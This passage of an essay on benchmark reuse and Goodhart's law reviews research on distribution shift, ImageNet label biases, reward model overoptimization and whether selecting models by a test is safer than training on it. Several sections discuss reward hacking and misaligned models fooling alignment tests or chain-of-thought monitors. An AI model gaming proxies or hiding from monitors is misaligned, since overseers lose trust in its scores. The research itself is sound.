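| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
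| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

*Results from Miller and colleagues. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the new probits that the line accounts for.*

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the original training data moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on different data, but not off it. The line was usually not the diagonal, so a model's two scores usually differed, even where the first almost perfectly predicted the second.

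Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose each example belongs to one of two classes, $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, and consists of $d$ measurements that are normally distributed around $\mu y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ of length 1 predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, so its population accuracy is $\Phi(w\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the new data multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also move the class means a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

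$$\Phi^{-1}(P_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(P_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,w\cdot\Delta.$$

Only the last term can move a classifier off the line. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $w$, so $w\cdot\Delta$ is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000 measurements. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 90% falls to 81.5%, so both lose about eight points and the better model stays ahead.

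### When the line breaks or reverses

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models rely on. Medical data can easily violate this condition. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models had to detect tumours in samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The variation remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

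Models that do better on the original data can even do worse on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an object that usually appears against one background in the original data and against another in the new data. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the original data and the worse it does on the new data.

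To look for such cases, Teney and colleagues took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the random seed and the length of training. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on the original hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the original ones, then fell. They also found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

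Earlier studies could miss this because they mostly compared different network designs, which tend to rely on similar features. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and fixed the length of training, the downward trends disappeared from their graph. However, the ordinary versions of each network differed little in accuracy on the original data, so these results are mainly a reason not to choose between nearly equal models by their benchmark scores. They don't suggest that a model with a much higher score is likely to do worse on different data.

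Wrong labels can also contribute. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

### Retraining on a deliberately different dataset

People use benchmarks to choose methods as well as finished models. A hospital rarely uses an ImageNet classifier as it is, but it may train the same network design on its own scans. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether the designs chosen for their ImageNet results are better in general.

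Researchers built a dataset that matched ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but differed in most other respects. Its classes don't overlap with ImageNet's. Its images come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web, and nobody checked the labels. The researchers used a language model that hadn't been trained on ImageNet to compare the captions with dictionary definitions, and they chose the best matches as the examples for each class. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

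Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known neural network designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to designs from the early 2020s. Because they hoped to see a particular ranking, they gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the range of settings in advance, widening it only if a model failed to train.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, which would happen by chance once in 362,880 tries. Their accuracies on the other dataset ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But when Salaudeen and Hardt divided each accuracy by AlexNet's, the improvements on the two datasets matched closely, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

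This is strong evidence that a decade of work on ImageNet produced at least some improvements that also work on other data. It may somewhat overstate how well gains carry over, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs partly by whether popular software libraries include them, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become popular.

### Tasks from outside the web

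ImageNot's pictures still come from the web, like ImageNet's. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets collected for practical purposes. They took 19 network designs pretrained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and trained them further on each dataset with extensive tuning.

Across the whole range, better ImageNet models generally did better. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, most of the relation disappeared:

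| Task | Gain per ten extra points on ImageNet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 2.9 points | 0.26 |
| Recognizing animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 points | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 points | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 points | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 points | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 points | 0.05 |

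*Calculated from the slopes that Fang and colleagues report for models above 70% on ImageNet. Each task has its own measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.*

The satellite result means little, since most models already exceeded 99% and had almost no room to improve. The eye disease result is more informative because there was still room for progress, but newer designs weren't improving scores. More varied training images, higher resolution and extra data raised scores by at least 3 points on the 100-point scale, yet a ResNet-152 with these changes did no better than the smaller ResNet-50.

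The correlations are imprecise because they are based on at most 18 models. For the cassava task, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.6. The evidence therefore shows that late ImageNet gains brought little improvement on these tasks, but not that the rankings were unrelated.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images explains the difference from earlier work. The 12 datasets in the best-known previous study all came from the web. When they tested one of these, CIFAR-10, with their own procedure, ImageNet accuracy again predicted success, even though it has only ten classes. Small training sets don't seem to explain the difference, because the earlier datasets were similar in size. The six practical tasks did have something in common, since on four of them, a model's average accuracy on the other five predicted its rank better than its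 ImageNet accuracy did.

### Learning the quirks of the labels

When an ImageNet picture shows several objects, its one label is usually the search term used to find it. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the same 50,000 images. They had a varied set of models propose labels. Wherever the proposals disagreed with the original label, five people judged whether each proposed object was present. A prediction counted as correct if it matched any confirmed label.

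Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The limited room for accuracy to rise near 100% doesn't fully explain this drop, because it also appears on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 100%. On that scale, the slope is 1.05 from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 and 0.69 from ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, the best single model. Errors that remain in the new labels could also limit the strongest models' scores.

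Beyer and colleagues found more direct evidence by calculating what an unbiased guesser would score. The guesser knows every correct label for a picture and picks one at random. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the guesser would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. To do that, a model has to learn which of several correct labels ImageNet's labelling process tends to favour.

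Beyer and colleagues call this overfitting to label biases, but it can happen without any reuse of the test set. A model can learn the biases from the training labels, and doing so will also raise its score on new pictures labeled by the same process. The original score can therefore be an accurate estimate of population accuracy and still overstate how well the model recognizes objects.

Even so, the rankings hardly changed. Among the 30 results that Beyer and colleagues list, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places, and the original scores within each pair differed by less than half a point.

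A larger relabelling, tested on a wider mix of models, gave a less reassuring result. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the images had several valid labels. The new labels raised the accuracy of multimodal language models, which handle both images and text, by 5 to 6 points, while models that had learned from ImageNet-style labels gained at most 1.2. EVA-02, the best image classifier, led GPT-5.4 by 18.8 points on the original labels and by 13.7 on the new ones.

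The top two and bottom three of the ten models kept their places, but the middle five, which were within 2.2 points of each other on the old labels, changed order. The three of these that learn from image captions overtook or closed in on the two conventional ones. The annotators saw suggestions from related caption-trained models and later from multimodal language models, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may have influenced the annotators. Part of the shift could therefore come from a new bias replacing the old one.

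### The assumptions behind a claim about ability

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats benchmarks like psychological tests, whose scores mean nothing about a person's abilities until someone has argued for the connection. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* writes this as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for additional assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion. To conclude from ImageNet scores that models are getting better at classifying images, one must assume that the scores hold for new images of the same kind, that they carry over to other datasets, and that the classes, labels and scoring rule capture what image classification is. Little adaptive overfitting supports only the assumption about new images of the same kind.

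ImageNet's top-5 score shows how much the last assumption can hide. If a picture of a dog sitting on a street is labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full credit for guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but none for guessing two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even though all five of those labels are plausible.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* concludes that ImageNet supports claims about rankings but not about absolute error rates on other tasks. The case against relying on absolute scores is strong. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt found that ImageNet models did significantly worse even on a recreation of ImageNet with pictures selected by their captions. They argue that ImageNet's labellers, who could see each picture, favoured stereotypical examples.

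The conclusion about rankings should be applied more narrowly, because the main transfer studies supporting it used images from the web. On the practical tasks Fang and colleagues studied, ImageNet accuracy separated old designs from modern ones but was a poor guide to choosing among the modern ones. Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when the models differ clearly in accuracy and the new data come from sources similar to the old.

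Recent work outside image recognition fits this. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared 13 methods for making predictions from tables of data and found that the same five performed best on biomedical data and on a general benchmark. *SHELF* (2026) tested how well 24 models that turn text into numerical representations identified the subjects of books and other texts. The model rankings on two natural collections had a correlation of 0.958, and the ranking on an artificial collection agreed with both, but less closely.

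Two benchmarks that claim to cover the same skill can still rank models differently. *BenchBrowser* (2026) retrieved existing test questions for particular uses of language models and compared how models ranked on them with how they ranked on the original benchmarks. Agreement was often low, and sometimes near zero or negative. Small samples don't explain this, because equally small samples from an original benchmark mostly ranked the models consistently. *BenchBrowser* suggests that the skill was defined differently or the grading rules differed.

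## Is choosing by a score safer than training on it?

Researchers who reuse a benchmark mostly choose among finished models by their test scores. A developer can also optimize a score more directly, by adjusting a model's parameters to raise it. If choosing is a much weaker kind of optimization, the small adaptivity gaps on benchmarks provide little evidence about what happens when developers train on a proxy.

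### Redrawing until a model passes

Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that choosing by a score is different in kind from training on it. In his example, developers want an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the goals they intend. One in ten of their training ideas produces an aligned model, and they have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. They run the test only at the end of training, discard any model that fails, and try another idea at random until a model passes.

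Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.$$

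Suppose the developers instead penalize the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to turn a fail into a pass. Training will then probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. If every model passes, a pass is no evidence of alignment, so the chance that the model is aligned stays at 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a guess about how the penalty would affect training.

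He compares this to trying to find a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence works fairly well, but putting the sentence on a poster around the corner works badly, because people who don't speak French can look up the translation before they arrive.

MacDermott also acknowledges that real validation is not random redrawing. Researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. He still thinks validation is much closer to redrawing than gradient descent is, and points out that overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem in practice. That observation fits his argument, but the other explanations for small adaptivity gaps also predict it.

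### Weak tests and ideas that fail together

Redrawing helps much less if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. In MacDermott's example, 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Passing the test then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to just under 2%. Even the 90% test from the first example would raise it only to about 8%. Several independent tests could make up for this, but if each one only doubles the odds, a model would have to pass seven for the chance to exceed 50%.

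The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, calls this very unrealistic, because the same community, and perhaps the same people, would come up with all the ideas. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, so the chance falls to 10% for a model that passes on the second attempt and about 1% for one that passes on the third. Developers who keep redrawing until something passes end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same rate as with no test. MacDermott agrees that redrawing helps only if some ideas work and others don't, but he doubts that every idea would work even if alignment turned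 out to be easy.

The reply's main objection is that training on a test can change both factors in Bayes' rule. Training may make the test less informative, but it may also make aligned models more common, for example by shaping a model's values before the model is capable of fooling the test. In the first example, the unspoiled test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by nine. If training makes the test useless, it has to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50% to do better than selecting with the unspoiled test. That is a large increase, but experiments collected in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggest that training against a sufficiently strong detector can make models honest rather than just better at hiding their lies.

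Redrawing is also expensive. Only 18% of models pass in the first example, so developers would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. If each training run cost $10 billion, as in the reply, a company that could afford only three would have a 55% chance of getting no model that passes.

MacDermott's argument therefore explains why choosing can keep a test informative, but doesn't show that choosing is always better. The test can stay informative because it doesn't influence the models it is applied to. This is only partly true of a reused benchmark, because earlier scores influence later models.

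### Taking the highest of many scores

Making many attempts may be riskier when we keep the model with the highest score than when we keep the first one to reach a fixed pass mark. If attempts are independent, a model that passes on the thousandth try is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. But the highest of a thousand scores comes from the far end of the distribution, where the proxy may be much less reliable than it is on average.

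Researchers have measured this effect with reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use them as proxies for human judgement in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the developer uses the one with the highest reward score without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

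*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared choosing by a score with training on it. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. Smaller reward models, trained on labels from this model, served as proxies.

To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. It is measured in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 nats for $n = 64$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

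$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it with an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$.

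Selection can therefore overoptimize a proxy without changing any parameters, but each further increase in $d$ takes many more samples. According to the formula, the gain in true reward falls back to zero at twice the $d$ where it peaks. If it peaked at $n = 100$, it would reach zero at about 5 million samples per prompt, far beyond the range of the experiment.

OpenAI said best-of-n suits only a small amount of optimization. In its experience, reinforcement learning could usually move a model about 10 nats from the original before the true reward began to fall, while best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to move that far. But in one project best-of-64 beat the reinforcement learning model, perhaps partly because best-of-64 could visit many more websites.

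But two methods with equal KL divergence may not have optimized the proxy equally. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement, and a model can change in many ways that increase the divergence without affecting its reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the true rewards were much more alike, though reinforcement learning did somewhat worse at first and reached a higher peak. In this experiment, then, selection was not clearly safer for a given gain in the proxy score, and the main difference was that large gains were harder to reach with it.

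### How little selection can do harm

Newer studies found that selection can do harm with far fewer samples. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-$n$ to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They describe four possible patterns as $n$ grows: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and decline from the start.

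Which pattern occurs depends on how good the highest-scoring answers really are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true quality of the selected answer as

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers whose proxy score is higher than a fraction $u$ of all answers. As $n$ grows, the factor $nu^{n-1}$ puts more and more weight on the top of the range. At $n = 64$, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of answers. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still fail under selection, because the average hardly depends on that top 1%.

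They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were on programming problems, and four of them led to clear losses:

| Reward model | Best $n$ | Fall in correct programs by $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
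| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

*Results from Gui and colleagues. A best n of 1 means that a randomly chosen answer was better than any selection by score.*

With three of these reward models, even choosing between two programs did harm. The other combinations are more reassuring, but only up to 32 samples. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores would hardly show until the number of samples, $n$, reached about 1,000.

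*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, so best-of-n can go wrong only through ranking mistakes. The same reward model can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one, so a proxy that is safe for one method may work poorly for the other.

The data used to train the proxy also limit how much either method can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, in a simplified setting, the gain in true reward grows at most roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the comparisons provide no more information about the true reward for further optimization to use.

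In their experiments, the best achievable reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ as $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000. Over that 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern was the same for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. The idealized form only reweighted 8,192 answers that the original model had already written, so the experiment can't show whether real training would find exploits that the original model almost never produces.

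### What people saw

Most of these experiments used another model or an automatic check as the true reward. Studies with human judges show that training on a proxy can improve or worsen a model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human judges found that a language model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had improved after 79 steps. By step 158 its quality had fallen severely, although its proxy score had kept rising.

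In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) found that training an image generator on a score produced correct images more often than choosing among its images by a score. Other researchers had trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward from an object detector, which checked whether images contained the right objects, colours and positions. Bhatnagar compared single images from this version with images that a separate model, which can read images, had chosen from sets of 16 made by the original. On 398 new prompts, people judged the trained version's images correct more often, by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another.

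The size of this lead depended on the automatic judge. In the first check, a detector similar to the one used in training gave a lead almost twice as large as the one people saw. A judge similar to the model that had picked the images gave no lead. Each method scored better with the judge that resembled its own proxy, so relying on either judge alone would have been misleading.

Training also made rare successes common. In 128 attempts per prompt, the trained version solved 20 prompts that the original never solved, while the reverse happened for three. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved half of those 20. Selection can return only what a model already produces, which limits both the successes and the exploits it can find.

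### One choice for all questions, or one for each

Picking a model on a benchmark and picking an answer with a reward model are both forms of selection, but they use different amounts of feedback. A researcher who picks the best of 1,000 finished models makes one choice for all 10,000 test examples, which takes about 10 bits to record. Best-of-64 sampling picks one of 64 answers separately for each prompt, which takes 6 bits per prompt, or 60,000 bits for 10,000 prompts.

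In the majority-vote attack, the best of the thousand random lists gets only about 51.7% of the labels right, even after flipping. Someone who could see which individual labels were right could score 100% with just one list and its opposite, by choosing between them for each example. A total score hides which labels are right, and the attack is so effective because it recovers some of that information from many totals. Agents that train on the validation labels already have it.

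Reinforcement learning also scores each answer, but it uses the scores to update the model's parameters. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in one answer out of a million, and the reward model always gives that mistake the top score. Best-of-64 will return the mistake about 0.006% of the time, however many prompts people submit. During reinforcement learning, any one answer is also unlikely to contain the mistake, but once one does, training can make the mistake more common in later answers.

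If the mistake is already common, selection offers little protection. When it occurs in 5% of answers, best-of-2 returns it about 10% of the time and best-of-64 about 96% of the time. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible answers and an average true reward of 0.31 without selection. If the proxy overrates two rare answers, best-of-n raises the true reward to 0.68 at $n = 8$, but by $n = 100$ it has fallen below 0.31. If the proxy overrates the most common answer, which is worthless, the true reward declines from the start. Wahi concludes that one can't rank training, selection and prompt-writing by risk without knowing where the proxy's errors are.

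Limiting feedback to a few bits protects well against errors specific to particular test examples, because exploiting thousands of unrelated errors takes a lot of information. It protects much less against an error that a single rule can exploit everywhere. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic judge scored explanations of defects. One prompt change that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision of the defect reports stayed the same. New examples scored by the same judge would probably not have exposed the problem.

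## Is the small overfitting evidence against strong Goodhart effects?

In its usual form, Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. In 2022, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gave the name "the strong version of Goodhart's law" to the claim that if people optimize a proxy effectively, results on the underlying goal eventually get worse, and may end up far worse than if they had done nothing. In one of Sohl-Dickstein's examples, teachers who concentrate on test questions can leave pupils with weaker skills overall.

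Sohl-Dickstein distinguishes this from overfitting, in which the proxy improves more than the goal. Suppose tuning raises a model's test set accuracy from 90% to 97% and its population accuracy from 90% to 94%. The adaptivity gap has grown from zero to three points, but the model has still improved. In the strong version, population accuracy must fall while the test score keeps rising. A small adaptivity gap is therefore only indirect evidence about the strong version, and direct evidence comes from checking whether models with higher test scores also do better on new data.

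In the replication studies, models that scored higher on the old test sets nearly always scored higher on the new ones too. Accuracy on the new ImageNet pictures rose from 44% for AlexNet to 72% for the best network tested, although researchers had competed on the old pictures for years. If the strong version of Goodhart's law applied to every proxy that people pursue for long enough, population accuracy should have peaked and then declined. It kept rising, so the strong version does not hold universally, at least for the amount of pressure that researchers applied.

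Sohl-Dickstein's main example from machine learning differs somewhat from benchmark reuse, because its proxy is the training data and its goal is accuracy on a test set. Fitting the training data too closely can reduce accuracy on other data, so researchers track a held-out score during training and stop when it starts to decline. Held-out scores thus help prevent one strong Goodhart effect, and the benchmark record shows that people can reuse them many times before they stop being effective.

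### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart effects into four types by what breaks the link between proxy and goal.

A *regressional* effect occurs because an imperfect proxy equals the goal plus error, so an option with a very high score probably has a favourable error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable. The chosen option is therefore worse than its score, but in their simple model, with normally distributed error, options with high scores are still better on average than the rest.

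An *extremal* effect occurs when pursuing high scores creates conditions where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a rule that predicts damage from measured wind speed could fail in the worst storms.

*Causal* effects come from acting on the system. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. Drilling pupils in general test-taking skills is less crude, but it also changes what the scores mean.

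In an *adversarial* effect, other people with their own goals respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

| Type | How it could arise on a benchmark | Would fresh examples of the same kind reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Researchers choose a model that was lucky on particular test examples | Yes |
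| Extremal | The top models rely on a pattern that holds only in data like the benchmark's | No, because the fresh examples contain the pattern too |
| Causal | Developers train on the test answers, or drill a model in the type of question | Yes for the answers, no for the drilling |
| Adversarial | Entrants work out hidden labels, or exploit a flaw in the grading rule | Yes for the labels, no for the flaw |

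*The benchmark examples and the last column are inferences from Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions.*

Testing on fresh examples reveals errors specific to particular test questions, whatever caused them. On SQuAD, for instance, the three models trained on the development set stood out immediately. But fresh examples cannot reveal errors shared by every question of that kind, so the replication studies and the Kaggle comparisons test thoroughly for regressional effects and only partially for the other three Goodhart effects.

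Some causal effects also had little chance to occur, because picking one finished model over another doesn't change the accuracy of either. This is part of why MacDermott considers choosing models by a score safer than training them on it.

### How much of the best score is real

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose researchers have 1,000 models whose population accuracies average 90%, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 2 percentage points. They score each model on $n$ test examples and choose the highest score. Luck adds an error with a standard deviation of

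$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{n}},$$

which is 0.3 points for 10,000 examples and 3 points for 100. The variance of the test scores is $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, and only the first part reflects real differences between models. If a model scores some distance above the average, the share of its lead that one should expect to be real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples this is $4/4.09$, or 98%. With 100 examples it is $4/13$, or 31%.

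| Test examples | Standard deviation of luck | Share of the lead that is real | Best score among 1,000 models | Expected population accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 98% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 82% | 95.9% | 94.8% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 31% | 98.9% | 92.8% |

*Approximate results. The last two columns assume that population accuracies follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%. A normal distribution would give the best model on 100 examples an impossible score of almost 102%.*

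With 100 examples, the winner's score overstates its accuracy by about six points, but choosing it still raises expected accuracy from the 90% of a random choice to 92.8%. In this setup, part of any score advantage reflects real accuracy, however many examples there are, so models with higher scores are always more accurate on average. The gap between score and accuracy can become large, but strong Goodhart effects never occur under these assumptions.

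The calculation assumes, among other things, that nobody used the scores to design the models. The majority-vote attack shows how much this assumption could matter, but even that attack does not change population accuracy.

Another assumption is that the models' population accuracies have a spread of 2 points. A spread of 0.3 points is realistic for the leading entries on a mature benchmark, and half of the winner's lead would then be luck even with 10,000 examples. The result also assumes that the models' luck is independent, although similar models share much of it.

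The most important assumption for the debate about Goodhart's law is that luck is the only source of error. Suppose each score also contains a lasting bias, which varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points and is unrelated to their real accuracy. For example, some models may have learned the labellers' habits. With 10,000 examples, the share of the lead that is real then falls from 98% to $4/8.09$, or 49%. Adding more examples of the same kind cannot raise it above 50%, because they all contain the bias.

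### Why luck is a mild kind of error

Sampling error shrinks as the test set grows, and it can never exceed 100 points. Large errors are also extremely rare. For a model fixed in advance, the chance that its score on 10,000 examples is off by five points or more is below one in $10^{21}$, by Hoeffding's inequality.

This rarity matters because picking the highest of many scores selects for rare events. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error, and ask what happens as people accept a smaller and smaller top fraction of options. They call the result weak Goodhart if further selection stops helping and strong Goodhart if it does harm.

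In their easiest case, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error is exponentially distributed. If the average error is 0.1, choosing higher scores raises the expected goal to 0.90, where it stays. An option that scores 3 is then no better or worse, on average, than one that scores 2.

If goal and error are both normally distributed, the score stays informative under much stronger selection. Let $\varepsilon$ be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that score and goal remain positively correlated among the selected options as long as the selected fraction is larger than roughly $e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$. In the example with 10,000 test examples, $\varepsilon$ is $0.3/2 = 0.15$, so researchers could choose the best of about 4.5 billion models before reaching that limit.

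Errors with a power-law distribution are much more dangerous, because very large ones are not especially rare. For these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than about $\varepsilon$ can be counterproductive. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, that limit is the top 15%. In both cases, the overall correlation between score and goal is about 0.99, so a high correlation across all options is weak evidence that taking the best one is safe.

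### What heavy tails do

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa examine the same question for goals without an upper limit. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error, and ask what the average $V$ is among options whose proxy score is at least $t$.

The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has *heavy tails* if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. Hardly anyone is 20% taller than the tallest person in a large city, because human heights have light tails. Wealth has heavy tails, so it is easy to find someone twice as rich as the richest person in a city.

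If true value and error both have light tails, a high score most likely comes from a fairly high value and a fairly high error together. If only the error has heavy tails, a high score most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary value.

For example, let $V$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can compare two kinds of error. One has the same distribution as $V$, and the other is heavy-tailed, exceeding $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1.

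| Minimum proxy score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

*Calculated from the two distributions. Scores of 100 would practically never occur with normal error.*

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection works nearly as well as with the normal error. But as selection gets stricter, the benefit shrinks until the chosen options are hardly better than random ones.

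Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the conditions exactly. Let $\bar F_X(t)$ and $\bar F_V(t)$ be the probabilities that $X$ and $V$ exceed $t$. The average true value returns to the average for unselected options if

1. $X$ and $V$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean;
2. $X$ is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of the two is almost always responsible for it;
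3. $V$ has sufficiently lighter tails than $X$, so that $t^p\,\bar F_V(t)/\bar F_X(t)$ approaches zero for some $p > 1$.

Conversely, if $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ approaches zero and $V$ is independent of $X$ and has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound as $t$ rises.

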